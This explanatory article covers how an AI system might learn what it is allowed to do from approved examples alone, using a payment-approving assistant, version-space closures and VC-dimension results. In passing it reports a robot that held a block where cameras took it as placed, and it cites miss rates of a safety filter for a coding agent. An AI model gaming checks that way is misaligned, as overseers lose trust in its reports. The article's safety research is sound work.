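# Learning what an AI may do from positive examples alone

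## What does it mean to learn from permitted acts alone?

Learning from permitted acts alone means working out a rule about what is acceptable from examples that are all acceptable. A new clerk who has seen a hundred payments approved and none turned down has this problem. So does an AI system trained only on acts that people were happy with. Learning theorists call it learning from positive examples and have studied it since the 1960s, when they asked how anyone could learn a language from correct sentences only. Roboticists encountered the same problem in machines that learn their limits by watching people work. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their operators intend, took it up in 2016.

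Suppose a firm has an AI assistant pay its invoices. Each payment is described by two numbers, the amount and the days since the supplier issued the invoice. The firm's rule, which nobody has given the assistant, permits payments of up to $500 made between 2 and 30 days after the invoice date. (The two-day wait gives the firm time to catch duplicate and fake invoices.) The assistant has a record of five approved payments: $60 after 5 days, $120 after 12, $250 after 26, $340 after 8 and $450 after 19. It has no record of a refused payment.

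### Acts, rules and two kinds of error

An act is anything the system might do, described using the information available to the learner. For AI agents that operate software, the description may need a lot of detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the recipient, file path, amount and payload of a request among the things a permission can depend on. The payment example uses only the amount and date so that each payment can be plotted on a chart. A real firm would also include the recipient.

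The permitted set is all the acts that are in fact acceptable. It can change with the situation in which the system acts. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes paired tests of AI agents. The two tests in each pair had the same task and offered the same score, but differed in what was authorized, so a shortcut could be fine in one and a violation in the other. A learner can handle this by treating each combination of situation and act as a single point. For the payments, the situation stays fixed, and the permitted set is one region of the chart.

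Let X be the set of all possible acts and P the permitted set, a subset of X. The learner receives positive examples x₁, …, xₙ, each known to lie in P. It also starts with a hypothesis class H, a collection of candidates for the permitted set. For the payments, H might hold every rule of the form "amount between a and b, age between c and d", or every upright rectangle on the chart. Realizability is the assumption that P belongs to H. The firm's rule satisfies this assumption, but if the firm also capped its total spending each month, no rectangle would express the rule and the assumption would fail. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk for lay readers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this one of the main problems with a related method, since the true model of the world is unlikely to be among the learner's hypotheses when "your hypotheses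 need to fit in your head". Most of the theory still assumes realizability.

After training, the learner allows a set A of acts. An act in A but outside P is a false permission, as when the assistant pays $4,000 after 10 days. An act in P but outside A is a false prohibition, as when the assistant refuses to make a payment of $480 after 28 days that the firm would have accepted.

Positive examples correct only the second of these errors. Suppose the assistant is considering two rules, "$60 to $450, 5 to 26 days" and "anything up to $10,000 within 90 days". Both agree with all five approved payments. If the firm now approves $480 after 28 days, the assistant can reject the narrow rule. No number of approvals can rule out the broad one, because everything the firm approves falls inside it, so only a refusal could do that. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and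 colleagues, 2026) states this formally: positive examples identify points that the learner must accept, and carry no information about the region it must reject. The learner needs something else to keep it out of that region, such as the choice of H or a deliberate preference for narrow rules.

For most AI systems, wrongly permitting an act is worse than wrongly forbidding one. If a system refuses a legitimate $480 payment, someone complains, an employee approves it by hand, and the firm loses a day. If it sends $4,000 to a fraudster, the firm may never recover the money. A system that searches for the best act its rule permits also does not sample the rule's errors at random. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that an optimizer will often set variables to extreme values when its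 objective does not depend on them. A rule that wrongly permits one act in a million can look excellent on average, but the system will choose that act if it scores highest.

This preference for caution has limits. A learner that refuses everything commits no false permissions and is useless, and where inaction does its own harm (an alarm that nobody raises, say) refusal is not even safe. *Authorization Architectures* accordingly recommends counting false denials as well as the attacks that a permission system stops. The tension shows up in deployed products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage filter that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run. The fast first stage lets through 6.6% of a set of real actions that overstepped what the user wanted, and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. With a slower second stage added, the filter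 blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it lets through 17% of the overstepping ones. (Anthropic counts a harmless action blocked as a "false positive". Learning theorists use the same words for the opposite error, a forbidden act allowed.)

### Why there may be no violations to learn from

Showing the learner some forbidden acts would help, but often nobody has any to show. Some are too harmful to stage, such as wiring money to a thief. Researchers can sometimes use a description instead. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers the text of a dangerous command to see whether they would approve it, and nothing dangerous ran. This method requires experimenters to already know which commands are dangerous, so it doesn't help with a violation that nobody has thought of.

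Some examples of forbidden acts are rare. To test its filter, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's coding agents and 52 real cases of overstepping. These sample sizes do not show how often agents overstep, but the company explains that the second is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it.

Many violations also leave no record. Ben-David and colleagues point to medical data, where doctors record confirmed cases of a disease and may leave healthy people unlabelled. Similarly, a payments ledger lists the payments that went out but not the one that a manager stopped with a phone call. Even with unlimited effort, it is hard to say what a representative sample of violations would be. Leslie Valiant, who founded the modern theory of learning in 1984, remarked that one can reasonably discuss how the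 attributes of elephants are distributed, but might prefer not to discuss the attributes of non-elephants. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) find the remark even more compelling for systems that generate text, because there is plenty of valid text to train on but no canonical distribution of invalid text.

Much training relies on positive examples. A person steers a car or guides a robot arm, and the machine learns from recordings that include no crashes. Supervised fine-tuning, a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant, has the same form. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) defines it as training that raises the likelihood of supplied target responses. Developers use it for safety as well as for skills. Because probabilities add up to one, other responses become less likely overall, but the data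 doesn't show which of these are forbidden and which are merely missing from the examples.

Activity logs are the most plentiful source of positive examples, but the least trustworthy. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests, but the paid testers caught the planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. A user's approval is therefore only some evidence that an act was permitted, while a positive example must be an act known to be permitted.

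Other kinds of training do use bad behaviour. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning, where a learned judge scores the model's responses, and with reinforcement learning, where a program such as a unit test scores them. Both methods can give the model low scores. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits such training objectives into a part for learning from good responses and a part for learning from bad ones. Penalties are useful where a program can detect violations. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, one model at first finished its task without a violation in 72.9% of attempts when its permissions were restricted. Training with a penalty for detected violations raised this share to 91.7%, while training on the task without the penalty lowered it to 25.0%.

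Bad examples help only if the training method treats them as violations, so adding them to the imitation data with a warning attached may not be enough. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that language models trained on such warnings picked up the behaviour they warned against. Its explanation is that a model trained to predict text learns what tends to follow a given context, not why the text is there.

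### Yudkowsky's conservative concept

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute brought the question into AI alignment. He spoke about it at Stanford University in May 2016. The notes to that talk (Yudkowsky 2016, in *The AI Alignment Problem*) cite two fuller treatments, Jessica Taylor's "Conservative Classifiers" and *Conservative concept boundary* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about alignment.

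The Arbital article opens with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit these answers.

| Rule | Is it simple? | New numbers it permits |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | Infinitely many, among them −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | Slightly less so | 7, 11, 17 |
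| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No, it is a bare list | None |

An ordinary learning method favours the first rule because it looks for the simplest way to separate positive examples from negative ones. Yudkowsky wanted one of the two in the middle, a simple rule that permits as little as possible without just listing the examples. He called this a conservative concept.

The burrito problem shows why a narrow rule is useful. An AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the ten was poisoned, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not include "not poisonous". The trainers might add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and label it bad, but the AI may then still accept ricin, and if they add ricin it may still accept radioactive iodine. They have to think of every danger and provide an example of each. A narrow rule excludes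 a burrito containing any of these substances, even if nobody thought of them, because the five good burritos contained none of them. The proposal rests on the hope that caution about anything unfamiliar can replace a list of every possible danger.

Yudkowsky's learner does see negative examples, but they help it very little, because all four rules in the table exclude 4, 14 and 28. The negative examples never varied along the dimensions where the dangers lie, so on those dimensions the learner is no better off than if it had seen only positive examples. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* removes the non-burritos and has the learner produce a 21st burrito after seeing twenty good ones.

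Yudkowsky wanted the narrow boundary drawn around the burritos themselves, as the AI models them, and not around their images, because a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one on camera. A comment on the same Arbital article describes a case from robotics that the commenter heard from the researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Yudkowsky also applied the idea to plans. A conservative planner would cook with ingredients from a shop, as people do, before it considered building a burrito by nanotechnology, and it might flag any unusual step for a person to approve.

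"Simple and narrow" is still a loose description. *Open-Category Classification* tried to make it more precise by having the learner minimize its errors on the examples plus two penalties, one for the complexity of the rule and one for the share of all possible inputs that the rule accepts. The answer then depends on how heavily each penalty counts. With one weighting the learner picks the odd numbers from 3 to 19, with another it picks the primes, and the examples don't determine which weighting is right. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that had seen 10,000 screwdrivers to make a fairly average new one. They didn't want it to make a tiny one that happened to be cheap, or to make none because it couldn't match an example exactly. But they were not sure that concepts "neither maximally small nor maximally simple" formed a natural kind. They also suggested a sharper definition, in which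 the conservative concept is whatever counts as unambiguously positive given the examples. Learning theorists had long had an exact version of this definition, in which the concept consists of the acts that every rule still consistent with the examples would permit.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the problem needed separate work. He argued in the Arbital comments that if some process can determine whether something is a burrito, an AI rewarded by that process can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" and stick to it. If no such process exists, he saw little hope of the AI extending the concept as intended. He also expected a conservative system to be at a significant disadvantage against a non-conservative one. Someone replied with an example in which the bad burritos were stale and the good ones fresh. An AI that maximizes the probability of "good burrito"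 may then push freshness far past anything in the examples and produce something very strange. Christiano's argument is strong where a reliable judge is available to check the AI's choices. With only a fixed stock of approved examples, the AI has to rely on its own confidence, which is a poor substitute for such a judge.

### Knowing the whole rule, or only keeping to it

According to the Arbital article, a conservative concept has to be "broad enough to permit the construction of a sixth burrito". The AI only has to make one more good burrito, which takes less knowledge than sorting every conceivable object into burritos and non-burritos.

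Suppose the firm uses its assistant to approve or reject whatever payments staff request. Eventually someone will ask for $480 after 28 days, and someone else for $520 after the same time. To judge both correctly, the assistant needs to know the boundary of the permitted set, which five approved payments do not determine.

Now suppose the assistant only has to pay a $300 invoice, on a day it chooses. It can pay after 12 days, well within the range of what the firm has approved before, without ever learning whether day 28 would have been acceptable. Knowing the whole permitted set would be enough for this task, but it isn't necessary. The task is harder if the invoice is for $470, more than any payment on record. No choice of date then brings the payment within the range of the examples, so the assistant must either hold back or act on a guess about the rule.

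## How can a learner be sure it permits nothing forbidden?

The assistant with the $470 invoice can avoid guessing by allowing a payment only when every rule that might be the firm's permits it. If the firm's rule is among the candidates and the recorded payments really were acceptable, this assistant never permits a payment the firm forbids. No equally safe assistant can allow more payments. Both claims have short proofs.

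### What all the remaining rules permit

Let S be the set of positive examples. Each candidate rule h is a set of acts, so h agrees with the examples when it contains all of them, written S ⊆ h. The candidates that agree make up the version space:

V(S) = {h ∈ H : S ⊆ h}

Any of these could still be the true rule. The closure of the examples is the set of acts that every one of them permits, which is their intersection:

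C(S) = ⋂ {h : h ∈ V(S)}

The cautious learner allows C(S) and refuses everything else.

Realizability means that the permitted set P is in H. The examples are all permitted, so S ⊆ P, and P is therefore in the version space. The learner allows only the acts in C(S), the intersection of all the sets in the version space. Since P is one of those sets, C(S) ⊆ P, and every act the learner allows is permitted.

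Suppose another learner gets the same examples but also allows some act x outside the closure. At least one rule in the version space forbids x, because otherwise x would be in the closure. If that were the firm's actual rule, the firm could have approved exactly the same payments, and the learner would be wrong to allow x. The learner can't tell from the examples whether this is the case. A learner that has to be safe whichever candidate rule is true must therefore stay inside the closure. Hanneke and colleagues credit this observation as the basis for the first characterizations of safe learning from positive examples.

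Wrongly allowing x need not be a rare mistake, as a construction used by Ben-David and colleagues shows. Suppose x makes up half of all the acts that come up, and the acts in S make up the other half. If h is the true rule, the positive examples still come only from S and look just as they did before, but a learner that allows x is wrong half the time.

### A box around five payments

Suppose the firm's record now holds five smaller payments: $20 after 3 days, $45 after 10, $80 after 5, $60 after 21 and $35 after 14. The firm's rule is still "up to $500, between 2 and 30 days", and the assistant considers every upright rectangle, "amount between a and b, age between c and d". A rectangle contains all five payments exactly when a is at most 20, b at least 80, c at most 3 and d at least 21. Every such rectangle contains the box from $20 to $80 and from 3 to 21 days, and the box is itself one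 of these rectangles, so it is the closure.

The assistant can now pay $70 after 18 days, although the firm has never approved that combination. Any rectangle that covers the record must extend to $80 to include one payment and to day 21 to include another, so it also covers $70 after 18 days. The assistant refuses to pay $90 after 10 days. The firm would have accepted that payment, but as far as the record shows, the firm's rule could be the box itself, which excludes it.

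If an employee then approves the $90 payment by hand, the box extends to $90. New examples can only remove rules from the version space, so the closure never shrinks and the assistant never has to withdraw a permission.

A record of refused payments would not have helped with rectangles. The box lies inside the permitted set, so it already excludes anything the firm would refuse, and it remains the smallest rectangle that fits all the evidence. The same holds for every class of rules that is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two rules in the class is also a rule in the class. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) includes upright rectangles and conjunctions (rules of the form "this, and this, and this must hold") among its examples of such classes.

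In other classes, a refusal can be useful. Suppose the only candidate rules were "at most $100" and "within 30 days". An approval of $50 after 10 days fits both, so the assistant could safely allow only payments that satisfy both. If the firm then refused $50 after 60 days, that would rule out "at most $100", and the assistant could safely pay $400 after 10 days.

### A richer class gives a smaller closure

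The $70 payment was safe only because every rule the assistant considered was a single rectangle. Suppose the firm might also have an exception, so the assistant adds rules made of two rectangles, which permit a payment that falls in either. One such rule is "$20 to $80 between days 3 and 14, and also exactly $60 after 21 days". It agrees with the whole record but forbids $70 after 18 days.

The five payments can be split between two rectangles in other ways, and each way excludes some payments. Only twelve separate payments are allowed under every split. They are the five on record and seven others that pair one of the three middle amounts ($35, $45 or $60) with one of the three middle ages (5, 10 or 14 days).

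| Rules the assistant considers | Closure of the five payments | $50 after 12 days | $70 after 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright rectangles | The box from $20 to $80, 3 to 21 days | Allowed | Allowed |
| Regions of any shape without dents or holes | A four-sided region with corners at ($20, 3), ($80, 5), ($60, 21) and ($35, 14) | Allowed | Refused |
| One or two upright rectangles | Twelve separate payments | Refused | Refused |
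| Every possible set of payments | The five payments on record | Refused | Refused |

Adding rules to H can only add rules to the version space, which can only remove acts from the closure. In the last row, the list of past payments is itself a candidate rule, so the assistant can only repeat payments it has seen. This keeps it from doing anything forbidden, but it also means the assistant has learned nothing beyond the examples.

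Yudkowsky's guessing game works the same way. If H contains the four rules in that table, the closure of 3, 5, 13 and 19 is just those four numbers, because the bare list is one of the rules. Without the bare list, the closure becomes the primes from 3 to 19, so the learner also permits 7, 11 and 17. The closure needs no weights like those in *Open-Category Classification*, but somebody still has to choose the rules in H, and the examples don't determine that choice.

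### Mitchell's two boundaries

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell developed version spaces in the late 1970s for learners that see both positive and negative examples, and made them the subject of his 1978 Stanford dissertation. A version space can contain too many rules to list, so Mitchell's method stores only the most specific rules, which permit as little as the examples allow, and the most general, which permit as much. Every rule between these also fits the examples. A positive example can make the most specific rules more permissive, and a negative example can make the most general rules stricter. An act that all the most specific rules permit is certainly permitted, an act that all the most general rules forbid is certainly forbidden, and the rest are undecided.

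With positive examples alone, the general edge may never move. If H contains "pay anything", that rule is consistent with every approval the firm could give, so the assistant can never be certain that a payment is forbidden. When the cautious assistant refuses a payment, the refusal means only that the examples don't show the payment to be permitted. It refuses $90 after 10 days and $4,000 after 10 days for the same reason, and has no grounds for treating one as worse than the other.

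Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, apply Mitchell's method to planning, where a program must learn what an agent can do before it can plan the agent's actions. Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold for the agent to carry it out. Their pessimistic learner first treats every conceivable fact as a precondition, which rules out the action everywhere. Each time it observes the action succeed, it deletes the preconditions that did not hold at the time. The remaining preconditions are the facts that held every time the action succeeded.

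The resulting model provably allows exactly the steps that every consistent model allows, so it is the closure in another setting. The optimistic learner starts with no preconditions and adds one only after an attempt fails.

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) had already studied the case with no failures to learn from. Their motivating example is a team of tiny robots that delivers a drug inside a patient's body and can't try again after a failure. They illustrate the method with a truck, a package and three places, A, B and C. In the first recorded run, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it.

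From this run alone, the learner concludes that the truck may drive from A to B only when the package is waiting at B, since the package was there the one time the truck made the trip. Another recorded run of the same trip, with the package somewhere else, removes the condition. The closure treats every coincidence as a requirement until an example breaks it. This restricts the truck more than necessary, but the same rule also excludes ricin from the burrito in Yudkowsky's example.

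The choice of H matters here too. Stern and Juba's learner treats each action on each particular object as a separate thing to learn, so a model learned with eight blocks can't be used with nine. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) let the learner assume that one rule covers all objects of a type, such as all trucks. This leaves fewer candidate rules, and each example gives more information about them. Their learner recovered the exact action model in all twelve standard planning domains they tried, from at most two recorded runs each. A closure can therefore be very cautious in principle and still reach the whole permitted set from few examples, if H is small and contains the right rule.

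### Why not pick a rule that fits?

Most machine learning takes the simpler approach of picking one rule that fits the examples, often the simplest. This works well when the examples include both permitted and forbidden actions. With enough such examples and a limited enough class of rules, any rule that fits will work, because one that is often wrong will eventually contradict an example.

Positive examples never contradict a rule that is too broad. The rule "no preconditions" fits every successful run of the truck, and no rule is simpler. A planner using this rule could have the truck unload a package it had never picked up. Similarly, the simplest rule that fits the payments is "pay anything".

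Picking the narrowest fitting rule is a better idea. With rectangles, this gives exactly the closure. But some classes have no single narrowest fitting rule. Ben-David and colleagues give a simple example, a class whose rules are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} where i is 3 or more. Once the learner has seen both 1 and 2, each remaining rule permits exactly one further number, and the examples don't show which is right. The closure is {1, 2}, which isn't a rule in the class. Any rule the learner picks therefore permits a forbidden number unless it is the true one. The twelve payments are a similar case, since no two rectangles contain those twelve and nothing else.

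Ben-David and colleagues show that a learner that must answer with a rule from the class can choose the extra number at random from a long list. Any particular forbidden number is then very unlikely to be the one permitted, so the expected share of false permissions is small. This is good enough when the acts that come up don't depend on the learner's choice, but not when somebody can inspect the chosen rule and request the one forbidden act it permits. They also prove that, for some classes, a learner that makes no random choices can succeed, but only by sometimes giving an answer that doesn't fit all the examples, even when a small share of false permissions counts as success.

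The closure avoids the problem because it doesn't require choosing any one rule. The set of acts it permits may be one that nobody would have proposed as a rule, but this is no disadvantage for an assistant that only has to decide which payments to make.

### Safe for every act, useful on average

The safety proof assumes only that the true rule is in H and that every example was permitted. It shows that the closure lies inside the set of permitted acts. Because the proof does not use probability, this holds for every act in the closure, however it was proposed. A fraudster may study the assistant's record, work out the box and design an invoice to exploit it, but any invoice the assistant pays is still one the firm's rule permits. Likewise, an optimizer can search the whole closure for the highest-scoring act without finding a forbidden one.

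The firm's choice of examples also doesn't affect safety, even if they are few, repetitive or all from the same week. With no examples, Stern and Juba's learner has no actions available, so it can't do any harm, but it can't do any work either.

Coverage is a different matter. Hanneke and colleagues set out the guarantee that Valiant asked for in 1984, which contains both parts. If A is the set of acts that the learner allows and D is the distribution from which the positive examples come, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

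A ⊆ P and Pr(x ∉ A) ≤ ε when x is drawn from D.

The first part allows no exceptions among the possible acts. The second allows the learner to miss a share ε of permitted acts, measured only on acts drawn the same way as the examples. The δ allows for bad luck in the draw, such as a record containing the same payment five times. The closure needs this allowance only for coverage, because it is safe whichever examples are drawn. For classes closed under intersection, Hanneke proved that the closure's share of errors falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, and all of those errors are false prohibitions.

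Stern and Juba make the same distinction in their title, which describes their learner as safe and "probably approximately complete". It is safe because any plan it produces will work. It may fail to find a plan for a solvable task, but this will rarely happen on tasks like those in the record. They point out that no finite number of recorded runs can guarantee more, because a useful action may be missing from all of them.

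In the payments example, the second half of the guarantee depends heavily on the distribution. If the firm's future invoices resemble the five on record, mostly small and a week or two old, the box may cover nearly all of them. If every permitted combination of amount and age were equally common, the same box would cover about 8%.

Safety depends just as heavily on its two assumptions. One fraudulent $4,000 payment in the record would expand the box to include thousands of forbidden payments. *Generalizing Version Spaces* describes requiring strict agreement with the data as a fundamental limit of Mitchell's approach. Aineto and Scala's learner can sometimes detect such problems, because contradictory evidence leaves it with no consistent model. An assistant that learns from approvals alone, with "pay anything" among its candidate rules, would get no warning, because that rule fits any record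 of approvals.

When the assumptions do hold, an adversary can't get the assistant to make a forbidden payment, but can still make it useless. The adversary could send the firm only legitimate invoices for more than $80, and the assistant would refuse every one.

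## Which kinds of rule can be learned from permitted examples?

The closure never permits a forbidden payment if the firm's rule is among the candidates, but for some classes of rules it stays nearly useless no matter how many payments the firm approves. Between 1987 and 1995, learning theorists found a test that identifies these classes.

### Measuring a class and its intersections

The test relies on the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it), which measures how rich a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of acts that the rules can split in every possible way. A class can split k acts in every way if, for each of their 2ᵏ subsets, it has a rule that permits the acts in the subset and forbids the rest.

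Rules of the form "amount between a and b" can permit both $100 and $300, either one alone, or neither. No three amounts can be split in every possible way, because a rule that permits the smallest and the largest also permits the one in between. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 2. For upright rectangles it is 4. In any set of five payments, at most four are needed to include the lowest and highest amounts and ages, and a rectangle that permits those payments also permits the rest.

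A class of rules can be learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden acts exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A low dimension limits how many ways the class can sort a batch of acts into permitted and forbidden. Rectangles, for example, can sort 100 payments in at most about 4.1 million of the roughly 10³⁰ conceivable ways, so a bad rule is unlikely to fit a large batch by luck.

Positive examples alone demand more. Let H∩ be the intersection class, which contains every rule that comes from taking finitely many rules in H and permitting only what they all permit. The classical result is:

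H is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the VC dimension of H∩ is finite.

"Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the true rule and the distribution of acts. Ben-David and colleagues trace this work back to B. K. Natarajan, who in 1987 studied learners that must answer with a rule from H and must never permit a forbidden act. Haim Shvaytser (1990) and Jyrki Kivinen (1995) let the learner answer with any set of acts. In a 1989 thesis, Mihaly Gereb-Graus characterized learners that may answer with any set and may also permit a few forbidden acts. The condition on H∩ is the same whether or not these errors are allowed.

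### Why the intersections matter

Suppose first that H∩ has finite VC dimension. The closure is an intersection of rules that contains every example. (Even if it intersects infinitely many rules, it matches some finite intersection on any finite batch of acts, and the VC dimension depends only on such batches.) If a region misses more than 5% of permitted acts, the chance that it still contains all of 200 examples is below 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. There are many such regions, but the number of ways they can sort a batch grows only as a power of the batch size, while the chance that any given one contains every example shrinks exponentially. With enough examples, then, every region in H∩ that contains them all, including the closure, probably misses at most 5% of permitted acts.

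Now suppose that H∩ has infinite VC dimension. Then for any k, there are k acts that the intersections can divide into permitted and forbidden in every possible way. Some intersection therefore forbids the first act and permits the other k − 1. At least one rule in that intersection must forbid the first act, and every rule in it permits the others, so H contains a rule that forbids only the first of the k acts. The same is true for each of the other acts.

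A learner that has seen some of these acts can't safely allow any of the others, because for each unseen act there is a rule that fits the examples and forbids it. Suppose there are k = 1,000,000 acts, the true rule forbids only one, and the permitted acts come up equally often. After 1,000 examples, the closure covers at most about 0.1% of the permitted acts. A large enough k makes this share as small as one likes.

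Hanneke and colleagues call the largest such k the one-centred star number, and cite a theorem that it equals the VC dimension of the intersection class. In practice, one can spot a class that is hopeless to learn from permitted examples by looking for a long list of acts, any one of which might be the only forbidden one.

| Candidate rules | VC dimension | What their intersections look like | VC dimension of the intersection class | Learnable from positive examples? |
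|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount between a and b | 2 | The same kind of rule | 2 | Yes |
| Upright rectangles | 4 | The same kind of rule | 4 | Yes |
| One side of a straight line | 3 | Regions with straight edges and no dents | Infinite | No |
| One or two ranges of amounts | 4 | Any number of separate ranges | Infinite | No |
| Everything, or everything except one act | 1 | Everything except a finite list | Infinite | No |

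### Lists of requirements

The learnable rules in the table are lists of requirements. An upright rectangle combines four requirements, a lower and an upper limit on both the amount and the age. The overlap of two rectangles is another rectangle, with the stricter of each pair of limits. Each added measurement, such as the number of payments already made to the supplier, raises the VC dimension by only 2.

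Valiant's *A theory of the learnable* (1984) gives a method for learning requirements about yes-or-no facts. The rules are k-CNF expressions (CNF stands for "conjunctive normal form"), which are lists of clauses that an act must satisfy. Each clause has at most k simple conditions, at least one of which must hold. Suppose the firm records whether the supplier is new, whether someone has verified the bank details and whether the payment is urgent. Its rule has two clauses, "not new, or verified" and "not urgent, or verified".

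With k = 2, the learner has 18 possible clauses, excluding those that always hold. Like the pessimistic planning learner in the previous section, it first requires all of them, which no payment can satisfy, and then deletes every clause that an approved payment breaks.

| Approved payment | Clauses left |
|---|---|
| None yet | 18 |
| Known supplier, unverified, not urgent | 12 |
| New supplier, verified, not urgent | 7 |
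| Known supplier, verified, urgent | 3 |
| New supplier, verified, urgent | 2 |

After three approvals, the learner also allows a non-urgent payment to a known supplier with verified details, although nobody has approved one. After the fourth, the two remaining clauses are exactly the firm's rule. At every step, the learner holds the strictest rule that fits the record, which is again the closure, and finds it without listing the version space.

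Valiant also bounded the number of examples needed. *A theory of the learnable* (2018), a blog post about the paper, quotes the bound for t facts as L(h, (2t)ᵏ⁺¹), where L(h, S) ≤ 2h(S + ln h). L(h, S) is the number of tries that makes S successes likely enough, and 1/h is both the acceptable share of false prohibitions and the acceptable chance of failure. Each example is a try, and it succeeds if it deletes at least one clause. As long as the rule refuses more than 1/h of permitted acts, each new example has more than a 1/h chance of success. There are fewer than (2t)ᵏ⁺¹ clauses, so the deletions must run out.

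With 20 facts, k = 2 and h = 20, the formula gives about 2.6 million approvals. Using the exact number of clauses, 800, reduces this to about 32,000. Any class is learnable in principle when there are finitely many facts, since the learner could eventually see every combination. k-CNF is useful because, for a fixed k, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the number of facts.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) also lists the subspaces of a linear space among the classes closed under intersection. Suppose each bookkeeping entry changes the balances of ten accounts, and the unknown rule is a set of linear equations, such as "the changes add up to zero". If two entries are permitted, so are their sum and any multiple of either. The closure contains every entry that can be built from the recorded ones in this way. Each approved entry outside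 the closure adds a dimension to it, so after at most ten such entries the learner knows the whole rule.

### Rules that trade one thing off against another

Suppose the firm accepts older invoices if they are smaller. It permits a payment when the amount plus $10 per day of age is at most $600. On the chart, this rule permits everything on one side of a straight line. The assistant knows the rule has this form, but not where the line runs or which way it slopes.

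If any number of payments lie on a circle on the chart, a straight line can separate each one from all the others, so some candidate rule forbids that payment and permits the rest. A class of rules with this pattern can't be learned from permitted examples alone. The closure of the approved payments is the polygon with those payments as its corners, and the rest of the circle lies outside it. If the firm's permitted payments all fall on the circle, the assistant can see a million of them and still refuse almost every new one.

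The class of all regions without dents or holes fails for the same reason. It is closed under intersection, but it includes all these polygons, so its VC dimension is infinite. The closure of the examples is sure to become useful only if the class has a finite VC dimension and is closed under intersection.

The circle is a hard case. If payments were spread evenly over its inside, a polygon drawn around them would soon cover most of it. But in practice permitted acts can cluster along a boundary, for instance when suppliers know roughly what the firm will accept and ask for as much as they can get.

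The difficulty is that the assistant doesn't know how to weigh age against amount. If the firm tells it that a day counts as $10, the assistant can calculate one number for each payment and learn an upper limit on that number. An operator who can fix the weights in advance therefore makes an otherwise unlearnable class of rules easy to learn.

The problem remains when yes-or-no facts replace measurements. Suppose 20 facts each carry an unknown number of points, positive or negative, and the firm permits a payment if its total stays below a limit. Firms often write risk scores in this form. Hanneke and colleagues point out that for any combination of facts, some choice of points forbids that combination and permits all the others. If the firm permits all 1,048,576 combinations and they are equally common, a record of 10,000 different ones lets the assistant handle less than 1% of payments.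 k-CNF rules use the same facts but don't have this problem.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, conclude from the classical results that "almost no interesting classes" are learnable from positive examples. This is fair for rules with unknown weights, but lists of requirements are learnable, and they make up a good part of what firms and regulators write down. Rules bounded by a straight line also become learnable if the learner can ask questions or has samples from a reference distribution close enough to the real one.

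### Everything is permitted except one unknown act

Suppose a firm will pay any account except perhaps one, which belongs to a fraudster. This class of rules looks the easiest in the table to learn. Its VC dimension is only 1, because a rule can permit or forbid any single account but no rule forbids two. If the record included refusals, the assistant could pay everyone until it saw a refusal, which would identify the fraudster's account.

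Approvals never narrow the search in this way. Each one shows only that a single account is permitted. For any account outside the record, the rule that forbids only that account still fits every approval, so the closure is just the list of accounts already paid. Although its class of rules is very simple, the assistant learns nothing beyond its examples, just as it would if every possible set of accounts were a candidate.

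Approvals alone cannot show that a risk is small enough to accept. Even if only one account in a million is bad, the loss from an assistant that pays every account depends on how often requests to pay the bad one arrive, and the approvals contain no information about this.

Suppose half of all requests are for the fraudster's account, and the other half are spread evenly over a million legitimate ones. The fraudster's account is equally likely to be any of the accounts. The assistant has seen 1,000 approvals and allows a share q of the accounts that it hasn't seen. It can't tell the fraudster's account from the other unseen ones, so it allows that account with probability q. The expected share of wrong decisions is about

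½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½.

The first term counts payments to the fraudster, and the second counts refusals of legitimate suppliers. The q cancels out, so the assistant gets about half of the requests wrong whether it pays everyone, pays nobody new or tosses a coin for each account. It could have done as well without any examples.

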